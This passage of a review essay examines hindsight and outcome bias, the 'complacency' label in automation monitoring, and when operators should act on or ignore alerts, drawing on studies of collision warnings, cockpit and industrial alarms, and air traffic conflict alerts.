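Later research suggests that the average effect is modest. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a standardised difference of 0.39, so knowing the outcome moved the average judgment by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.35 when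 the groups are of equal size, so the two results are similar. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for general facts, than for real events and case histories. An accident file is a case history, so the average may overstate the bias of someone reading one.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants and found a standardised difference of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed replication, Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result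 in nearly the same words, so the two failures may not be independent. The bias is well supported across the wider literature, but these mixed results don't justify correcting for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every judge's estimate.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities so that they could separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only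 in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

In medical cases, people might suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice of the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). A driver who takes over from an automated car is in a similar position to the man who takes the $200. If a simulation later shows that the car would have coped, people may think less of her takeover, although she could not have known this when she took the wheel.

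In another of their experiments, the worse decision had the better outcome. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each of them would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. The classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red ones, but not after a red card. The classmate who lost had switched after a black card and the one who won had switched after a red card, so the loser had made the better decision. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner choose for them again, and only one became less willing. For the loser, 12 of 29 became less willing and three became more willing.

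Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their first experiment whether results should count. Seven said no, but they still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. If they had believed that results should count, it might be unfair to call this a bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These differences are larger than in the original experiment, probably in part because nobody could remember and repeat a rating from the other version. Even after a death, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero.

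Most people in this replication said they should take the outcome into account, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale in every condition. They were applying a standard they believed in, though it is a poor one for rating a decision when they already had all the relevant information. People who said outcomes should not count also rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 against 0.96. The bias therefore also appears in people who reject the standard, but this evidence comes from only 44 people.

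Two experiments on doctors who used AI advice are relevant only indirectly. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI system than for disagreeing with it, and were more lenient when they knew the system's error rates. The news site HealthExec reports that Kevin Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 US adults judge physicians who accepted or rejected AI advice. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability, but accepting advice to give nonstandard care did not. Every scenario in this second study ended in harm, so it can't show how much a good outcome would have made the verdict more lenient. To find that out, researchers would need to keep the advice, error rates and decision the same and vary only whether the system turned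 out to be right.

### What reduces these biases

Asking judges to ignore the outcome barely works. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, but they averaged several kinds of remedy together, so one of them could still work.

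The best candidate for reducing hindsight bias is to have judges consider how things could have turned out differently. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case with several possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. But the task has to be easy. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to list ways the war with the Gurkhas could have ended differently, and found that asking for ten made the real outcome seem more inevitable. People seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. A judge of the lane-keeping driver might therefore do better to write down two ways the trip could have ended safely than to attempt a full list.

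According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before people gave their ratings. Baron and Hershey recommend reconsidering the decision from the point of view of the person who made it, though they did not test this.

Hiding the outcome is more reliable than any of these, because an outcome can't influence a judge who doesn't know it. Recording a verdict before revealing the outcome may also help. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, students gave equal ratings to 46% of the matched pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating.

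Hiding a crash from the judge is difficult because people don't investigate uneventful trips. An investigator could remove the ending from the file and mix the file with others on ordinary trips, but the judge may still be able to infer the ending. Whoever compiled the file knew about the crash, and the judge could infer what went wrong from a full page on worn lane markings. To prevent this, the compiler would have to record the same facts, in the same detail, for every trip.

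### Is "complacency" an explanation?

When an operator misses a failure in the automation she is monitoring, people who know about the failure often call her complacent. In *Human factors and folk models*, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) call complacency a folk model, an everyday explanation that lacks scientific backing. They argue that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe.

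The second charge is the most serious. Suppose an investigator says a driver missed the drifting car because she was complacent, and the only evidence of her complacency is that she missed it. The explanation is circular, and no fact about her could refute it. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

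In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three concepts that they said the critics had dismissed as folk models: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around her. They argue that all three are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and self-reports. If so, a study can find that an operator's trust was low even though she missed a failure, and explaining a miss by high trust is no longer circular. But complacency, the critics' main example, isn't one of the three. It needs its own measure, which requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

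In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because a person with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. They suggested defining complacency as checking less often than an optimal monitor would. Moray later used "scepticism" for the opposite fault, checking too often.

Even an optimal monitor can miss a failure. For example, an operator supervises four machines, each with its own display, and can look at one display per second. The machines fail equally often and do equal damage. When one fails, its display shows a fault for three seconds, after which the damage is done. The operator checks the displays in turn, returning to each one every four seconds. If a fault begins in the first second after she looks away, it disappears before she returns, so she misses a quarter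 of the failures.

No other schedule does better, because a look at a display can catch only faults that began there in the previous three seconds. Every second, the four machines together add four seconds of possible starting times, and the monitor's one look covers at most three of them. Even the optimal monitor will therefore miss about a quarter of failures, or about five in a year with 20.

Suppose that one of the four machines is automated and fails only a hundredth as often as each of the others. If the operator looks only at the other three, she sees each of them every three seconds and catches all their failures. Each time she looked at the automated machine instead of one of the others, she would catch any failure from three seconds of its operation but miss any from three seconds of the other machine's, where a failure is 100 times as likely. Unless a failure of the automated machine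 does more than 100 times as much damage as a failure of another machine, the optimal monitor never looks at it and misses all its failures. To someone who knows only that the automation failed and that she wasn't looking, this will seem a clear case of complacency.

A missed failure can still be evidence of complacency, for the same reason that a crash can be evidence of carelessness. In the version with four equal machines, suppose a second operator looks at each display only every eight seconds and rests in between. She misses five-eighths of the failures. If an investigator thinks at first that an operator is equally likely to be either of these two, then after one missed failure the chance that she is the one who checks too rarely is:

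(0.5 × 0.625) / (0.5 × 0.625 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71

A record of where she looked would be much better evidence. It would also expose the second operator when she happens to catch a failure, as she does three times in eight.

Applying the optimal-monitor standard requires knowing the failure rates, how serious each kind of failure would be, and how long each look takes. Researchers can set these values in a laboratory, but an accident investigator can usually only estimate them. The values must also be ones the operator could have known, or hindsight will bias the standard itself. An investigator who has just seen the automation fail may assume a failure rate that nobody would have guessed the day before, and conclude that the operator should have checked more often.

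Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, adopts much of Moray and Inagaki's argument. It defines complacency by three features: a person is monitoring an automated system, she checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and her performance observably suffers as a result, usually because she misses a failure or responds to it late. The second feature addresses the charge of circularity, because researchers can count checks without knowing whether anyone missed anything. But the third makes the verdict depend partly on luck. If two operators neglect the same display equally and a fault appears during only one operator's shift, only that operator counts as complacent.

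Some of the measures they review fit this definition better than others. In a common experiment, people steer a simulated aircraft by hand while automation monitors the engine gauges, and researchers count the faults that both the automation and the person miss. They then compare this count with how many faults people miss when they monitor the gauges without automation. A worse result with automation doesn't by itself show complacency, because paying less attention can be appropriate, as it was for the automated machine in the example above.

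Eye tracking is more direct because it records how often a person looks at the gauges. Manzey and colleagues have also counted how many readings people check before accepting an automated diagnosis, and compared this with the number needed to verify it. This measure can be used even when nobody has missed a failure, but checking every reading is optimal only for someone who has the time.

De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) tested two models by asking 200 airline pilots about the last time automation had surprised them. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency comes from overtrust and builds up as long as nothing contradicts it. In Rankin and colleagues' model, pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation until something no longer fits. Of the 180 pilots who reported a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust. Among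 those who said how they had discovered it, 89% had noticed it themselves. Only 38 of the 315 causes the pilots gave, or 12%, were too much trust or complacency. De Boer and Dekker conclude that Rankin and colleagues' model fits better on all three points.

This conclusion is stronger than the survey supports. Parasuraman and Manzey's model implies only that one failure may greatly reduce trust, and these pilots had a median of 7,500 flying hours, so a single surprise gave many of them little reason to change their minds. The survey also could not include surprises that nobody noticed, which complacency would be most likely to produce. The 12% is a share of all causes, whereas the article's 63% for system malfunction, the most common answer, is a share of events. Pilots cited too much trust or complacency in 21% of events, and even that figure depends on their recognising their own complacency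 and admitting it. De Boer and Dekker don't take the pilots' answers literally, since they interpret "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots did not understand the system.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since broadened their criticism to the whole field. They say it treats human variability as a defect to remove, when no system would work without it. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which software pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. Pilots had not been told the software existed, so closer monitoring could hardly have made up for that. But an operator can still be complacent if they know what to watch, have time to watch it, and look much less often than the risk requires.

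## When is it right to act on an alert or ignore it?

How often an operator should look at a display depends on how likely a fault is and how much damage it would do. The same two things determine whether a driver should brake when her collision warning sounds. If the hazard is rare, most alerts will be false, but she may still be right to brake for every one.

### Why most alerts for rare hazards are false

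Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 situations a driver meets contains a hazard. This share is the base rate. Her collision warning sounds in 95% of the situations with a hazard, which is its detection rate or sensitivity, and in 5% of those without one, which is its false alarm rate. Over 100,000 situations, the results are:

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert sounds** | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
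| **Alert is silent** | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 1.9%. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

PPV = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The device is good at telling hazards from harmless situations, but it meets 999 harmless situations for every hazard, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that collision warnings would have this problem however good the sensors became, because collisions are so rare.

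The predictive value therefore depends on the road as well as the device. The same warning is right 16% of the time on a road where 1 situation in 100 is hazardous, but only 0.19% of the time where 1 in 10,000 is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that operators can learn the predictive value from experience, but not the alarm's detection and false alarm rates.

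### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of a hazard, given what the driver knows. *C*F is the cost of a needless response, such as a jolt or a small risk of being hit from behind. *C*M is the cost of ignoring a real hazard, counting only the harm that braking would have prevented. If she brakes, her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*F. If she doesn't, it is *p* × *C*M. Braking is better when *p* × *C*M is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*F, which rearranges to:

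*p* > *C*F / (*C*F + *C*M)

If a needless response does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real hazard does 200, a driver should respond whenever the probability of a real hazard is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. An alert with a predictive value of 1.9% is well above that threshold. The expected harm is about 0.98 units from braking and about 3.73 from ignoring the alert, so she should brake every time.

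In hindsight, about 98% of those responses (4,995 of 5,090) will look like mistakes, and anyone who judges them by outcome will count them as over-reliance. A passenger may say that the driver overtrusts the warning, even if the driver knows that each alert is probably false. She can trust the warning exactly as much as its capability justifies and still brake at every alert, so nobody can infer her level of trust from how often she brakes.

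Ignoring alerts can be right too. On the road where only 0.19% of alerts are real, the probability is below the threshold, and the driver should not brake because of the alert alone. About one in every 527 alerts she ignores there will be real, and after that one people will say she distrusted a warning meant to protect her. The threshold also depends on the traffic. If a lorry is following so closely that needless braking does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5/205, or 2.4%, and even the 1.9% alert no longer justifies hard braking.

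Often she can also look before deciding. If a glance always shows whether the hazard is real and leaves time to brake, it is better than braking at once as long as the loss from glancing is less than 0.98. But even if glancing causes no other loss, it is worse than braking at once if it would make her too late for more than about 26% of real hazards.

People check almost every alert when they lose little by checking. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes a simulated mining task in which 60 students operated a drill while a tone signalled when a cart in a hidden window was ready. They answered about 97% of the tones, whether the system's false alarm rate was 3% or 15%. Students lost three minerals for each second they looked away from the drill and gained 100 for a ready cart, so if a look took two seconds, it was worthwhile whenever the chance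 of a ready cart was above 6%. The tones were right more often than not, so the students had no reason to be more selective.

### When the alert is silent

The same calculation applies when the warning stays silent. Five of these 94,910 situations contain a hazard, so the remaining probability is about 0.0053%, and multiplying it by 200 gives an expected loss of about 0.0105 per silent situation. An extra check is worthwhile only if the loss from checking is smaller than that, even if the check would catch every hazard the device missed. Without the device, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, and a check would be worth up to 19 times as much. A driver who skips a check that involves a loss of 0.05 is therefore relying on silence, and she is right to do so.

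These figures apply only if the device is working. A 1% chance that it has failed altogether raises the expected loss to only about 0.0125, but a driver who sees a fault light should go back to an expected loss of 0.2. The figures also cover only the hazards the device is meant to detect, and the driver of a Level 2 car still has to watch the road for many other reasons.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

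In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) analysed how people should respond to warnings and distinguished compliance from reliance on silence. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of carburettor ice, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on silence by doing nothing about ice while the warning stays off.

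In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that there is no hazard when the alert is silent. The driver's warning shows why false alarms and misses should then have different effects:

| | Share of alerts that are real | Chance of a hazard during silence |
|---|---|---|
| **Original warning** | 1.87% | 0.0053% |
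| **Twice the false alarm rate (10%)** | 0.94% | 0.0056% |
| **Twice the misses (90% detection)** | 1.77% | 0.0105% |

When a system gives more false alarms, its alerts become less informative but the meaning of its silence hardly changes, so a sensible driver would comply less with alerts, if they responded at all. When the system misses more events, its silence becomes less informative and the meaning of its alerts hardly changes, so the driver would check more while it is silent.

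People don't keep compliance (acting when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't) entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alert for the gauge, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

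Misses did not reduce compliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on the alert's silence. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds. While their alert was silent, they also followed the target less accurately than the perfect-alert group, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though their alert never missed a failure.

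The students may have had a good reason to look at the gauge before an alert. Because 44% of alerts were false, knowing the gauge's position in advance would help them judge whether the next alert was real. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the group responded slowly, but the group might have responded even more slowly without the early looks.

This explanation fits a later experiment less well. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) showed 60 students blurred grids of digits and asked whether each contained a 3. A red or green cue came before every grid, so there was no gauge to watch in between. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time in both, but red cues were right 75% of the time in one and 95% in the other. Students with the less accurate red cues made no measurable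 use of the green ones. In the other two groups, the green cues differed in accuracy, but this had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones.

Some researchers had suggested that false alarms do wider damage because people notice them more than misses. In this study, the students learned after every grid whether they were right, so both kinds of error were easy to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any loss of confidence in the system makes them check for themselves.

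People don't always rely less on an alert's silence when it gives more false alarms, especially if it also misses fewer hazards. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The alert gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses for one group of 12, and four false alarms for every miss for another 12. The second group's tracking error was lower (245 against 274), apparently because they spent less time checking the traffic display. But about 70% of their alerts were real, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit where hazards are very rare.

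Designers who want fewer misses usually have to accept more false alarms, because a device that triggers on weaker evidence also triggers more often when there is no hazard. The driver's warning triggers too easily to minimize the total cost of misses and false alarms. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a hazard, the best setting would detect about 88% of hazards and give a false alarm in about 1.6% of situations without one. For a driver who always complies, this would reduce the total cost over 100,000 situations from 5,995 to about 4,120. But about 95% of alerts would still be false, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't show that the designers chose badly.

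### Probability matching

If a driver knows nothing about an alert except its predictive value, under the threshold rule she should respond to every alert or to none. Many people instead respond to a share of alerts roughly equal to the share that are real, which psychologists call probability matching. Suppose 70% of alerts are real and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who responds to every alert is right 70% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 70% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, because the alerts she skips are as likely to be real as the ones she answers.

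The loss from matching is much larger when the two kinds of error carry unequal penalties. If the driver brakes for all 5,090 alerts, her total penalty is 4,995, all from needless braking. If she matches, braking for a random 1.9% of them, it is about 18,700, hardly less than the 19,000 for ignoring them all.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of people matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were true, while about 10% used an all-or-none strategy (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*). Ellerby and Tunney describe a similar tendency to match in other repeated choices, where it reduces people's total reward (*Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*).

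Manzey and colleagues found less matching. They had 56 students in a simulated chemical plant respond to alarms about faulty containers while also ordering supplies. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were real, and students could not check which ones. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding was the better choice when more than 50% of alarms were real. Average response rates rose with the share of real alarms, which looked like matching at the lower levels. But 35 of the 56 students responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. The averages combined these students with the other 21, who responded to some alarms and ignored others. Most of those 21 responded more often than matching would predict.

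*Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) reports trust ratings from what appears to be the same group of students. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were real, and higher when only a tenth were. The students seem to have rated how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always false is easy to deal with. How often they responded depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Someone may therefore ignore an alarm because it is probably false, regardless of how much she says she trusts it.

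In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check each alarm, which took about eight seconds away from ordering supplies. Students then almost never ignored alarms. Even when 90% were false, they checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. But where at most half the alarms were real, students completed about 14 fewer orders on average than in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. The group with the fewest real alarms had only about four real ones per block of 100 containers, and catching all four instead of ignoring them gained 16 points, so checking there probably lost more points than it gained.

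The students were also more willing to risk responding needlessly than to risk missing a fault, even when the two risks were equal. Those whose alarms were 90% reliable often accepted a 10% risk of responding needlessly, while those whose alarms were 10% reliable rarely accepted a 10% risk of missing a fault. The points system did not justify this difference, but it would be sensible in a real plant, where missing a fault usually does more harm than responding needlessly.

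Telling people how likely an event is may help more than reducing false alarms. In an experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), adding the probability of freezing to a forecast improved people's compliance and decisions more than lowering the false alarm level did.

### When the alarm is better than the person

People usually have some evidence of their own and must decide how much weight to give the alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students in four groups of 20. The students judged whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. Students gained ten points for each correct decision and lost ten for each wrong one. After 60 trials alone and some training with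 the system, they did 200 trials with red and green cues. For half the students, the cues were right 90% of the time, which was more accurate than the students themselves. For the other half, the cues were right 70% of the time, which was less accurate. In each half, 20 students also learned after every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance with *d*′, a score for how well someone tells faulty products from good ones. The table converts their average scores into the percentage of correct decisions for someone who makes both kinds of error equally often. The last row shows the best possible result, calculated for the case where the system's errors are unrelated to the student's.

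| | With the better system | With the worse system |
|---|---|---|
| **System alone** | 90% | 70% |
| **Students alone** | 81% | 81% |
| **Together, without feedback** | 84% | 79% |
| **Together, with feedback** | 89% | 79% |
| **Best possible together** | 92% | 84% |

Without feedback, students with the better system did not do significantly better than students working alone, and they would have scored higher by copying its cues. Feedback raised both compliance and reliance on the green cues and brought the students' accuracy close to the system's. Students with the worse system did significantly worse than those working alone, and feedback did not help.

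After training, students rated their trust in the better system at 3.35 out of 5 on average, about the same as their confidence in their own decisions (3.48), although the system was clearly better than they were. Their confidence did not predict how much they used either system. Trust predicted their reliance on green cues, though only modestly (a correlation of 0.31), and did not predict their compliance with red ones. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the task as teamwork and felt both partners should contribute, however good or bad each was.

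Wiczorek and Meyer also say that students should have ignored the worse system, but the last row of the table suggests otherwise. Even a weak cue can help when a product's length leaves a student unsure. Ideally, the cue would shift the length at which a student calls a product faulty by ln(0.7/0.3)/1.79 ≈ 0.5 times the normal spread of lengths, where 1.79 is the students' own *d*′. Their average shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6, so on average they did not give the cues far too much weight. They may have looked at the bars less carefully when they had a cue, or followed the cues on the wrong trials. Either would make their results worse without showing that they should have ignored the system.

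## What have reviews of real alerts found?

Wiczorek and Meyer could score their students because they had decided in advance which products were faulty. Someone who reviews real alerts doesn't start out knowing which ones were true, and a good response can remove the evidence that an alert was true. If an air traffic controller turns an aircraft after a collision alert, the two aircraft pass safely, just as they would after a false alarm. If a doctor cancels a prescription after an allergy alert, the patient stays well, and nobody finds out whether the drug would have caused a reaction.

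Alerts that nobody acts on are easier to judge, because events then unfold as they would have without the alert. But these alerts are not typical, since people are more likely to act on alerts that look real. Suppose 50 of 100 alerts are true, and controllers act on 45 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones. Only 5 of the 40 alerts they don't act on are true, so a reviewer who looked only at those 40 would estimate that 12.5% of all alerts are true, instead of 50%.

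Reviewers therefore have to work out what would have happened if nobody had responded. For aircraft, they can project the original courses forward. For prescriptions, they can read the patient's chart and check whether the danger described in the alert applied to that patient. For cars, they can watch video of the road and judge whether a crash was likely. All three methods require judgment, so a reviewer who knows the outcome may show hindsight bias.

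### Air traffic conflict alerts

A conflict alert sounds when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow, which at cruising altitude usually means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To check an alert, a reviewer can calculate how close the aircraft would have come on their original courses. If *r* is the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and *v* is its velocity relative to the first, the time until they are closest is:

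*t* = −(*r* · *v*) / (*v* · *v*)

Suppose two aircraft fly at the same altitude, each at 8 nautical miles a minute, one heading east and the other north. When the alert sounds, the northbound aircraft is 20 miles east and 16 miles south of the other. Then *r* is (20, −16), *v* is (−8, 8), and *t* is 288/128 = 2.25 minutes. By then the northbound aircraft would be 2 miles east and 2 miles north of the other, or about 2.8 miles away, so the alert is true. If the controller turns one aircraft and they pass 7 miles apart, the same alert would look false when judged by the actual distance.

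The answer also depends on when the projection starts. If the controller turned the aircraft a minute before the alert, a projection from the moment of the alert may show the aircraft passing each other safely, although the conflict was real when the controller noticed it. If a pilot already had an instruction to turn, a straight-line projection may show a conflict that was never going to happen.

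In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used recorded tracks to classify 495 alerts as true or false and to see what the controllers did. Of these alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that 47% of 497 alerts at five centres were false.

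Wickens and colleagues looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Not responding to a false alert isn't a failure, so a higher rate of non-response doesn't by itself show a cry wolf effect.

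Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which may explain the result. A controller who has already seen a conflict on the radar will deal with it whether or not she believes the alert. However, the study compared centres with one another, and even the lowest false-alert rate was 28%. If false alerts had made controllers at all five centres somewhat less responsive, the comparison might not have shown it.

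Some responses may also not show up in tracks, such as when a controller warns two pilots about each other without changing either course. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) used voice recordings as well as computer data, so it could count such warnings. It covered 607 conflict alerts at 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts at centres that handle cruising traffic, or to 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of these unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time.

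Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance. This is much higher than the 45% that Wickens and colleagues called false, partly because a nuisance alert can be true. If the controller has already given the instruction that will resolve a real conflict, an alert about it gives her no new information.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithm. Even without a cry wolf effect, needless alerts interrupt controllers' work, which is a reason to reduce them. But the 2007 report measured only how common such alerts were, not how much work they disrupted.

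In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of traffic over West Africa. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false. In 229 cases there was only one aircraft. The system had incorrectly combined the aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, and treated the two as separate aircraft about to collide. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all.

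These 258 alerts were false whatever the controllers did. The 55 other false alerts are less certain, because each involved two aircraft and the reviewers checked how far apart the aircraft stayed. A controller's intervention could have kept some of those aircraft apart.

Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers, of whom 19 said they analysed these false alerts before acknowledging them and seven said they simply inhibited them. Expecting almost nothing from an alert that is right twice in 315 times isn't distrust, but inhibiting it without looking may still be under-reliance. If nothing else would catch the conflict, a look is worthwhile whenever missing a conflict is more than about 160 times as bad as the interruption. These controllers had other, more accurate alerts that predicted conflicts earlier, which makes inhibiting this one easier to defend. There were no accidents or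 reportable incidents in the 11 months, but two true alerts are too few to show much about whether inhibiting the alerts was safe.

### False and unnecessary collision warnings

Other people do respond less after false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, student pilots complied less with their traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) found a cry wolf effect among drivers in a simulator, but it depended on whether they could see why the alarm had sounded.

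They classify alarms by asking whether the designers intended the alarm in that situation, whether the driver can understand what set it off, and whether it is useful. These correspond to the purpose, process and performance dimensions of trust. The answers give eight kinds of alarm, including these four:

| Kind of alarm | Intended | Understandable | Useful | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Yes | Yes | Yes | The car ahead brakes hard and the driver hasn't noticed |
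| **Unnecessary** | Yes | Yes | No | The car ahead slows to turn off and the driver has already seen it |
| **Nuisance** | No | Yes | No | A metal road sign on a bend triggers the alarm |
| **False** | No | No | No | Sensor noise triggers the alarm on an empty road |

The "nuisance alerts" in the 2007 air traffic report are mostly what Lees and Lee call unnecessary.

The study's 64 drivers each met 17 events in a drive of about 27 minutes. Twelve were harmless, such as a parking car that straightened up at the kerb. Four began in a similar way but turned dangerous, for example when the parking car pulled out. In the last event, also dangerous, a parked car suddenly entered the road. One group had no warning system, and another had alarms only for the five dangerous events. A third group had those five alarms plus 12 unnecessary ones, one for each harmless event. The fourth had the same five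 plus 12 false alarms, which sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events. In both the third and fourth groups, 5 of the 17 alarms were real, so the predictive value was 29%.

Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the false ones. Part of this difference came from the events themselves, because drivers also braked for harmless events without an alarm, though less often. More importantly, the two groups also responded differently to true alarms in the four dangerous events that developed gradually. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than those with an accurate system, much like drivers with no warning.

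Drivers' trust followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate one and 2.5 for the one with false alarms. The first two ratings did not differ significantly.

A predictive value of 29% therefore had opposite effects, depending on what the driver could see. This makes sense because 4 of the 16 gradual events turned dangerous, and a driver who saw a car edging out from the kerb couldn't tell whether it would stop. Braking was reasonable even when the car did stop, because she could know only afterwards that the alarm was unnecessary. A driver who heard an alarm with nothing near her could see that there was no reason to brake.

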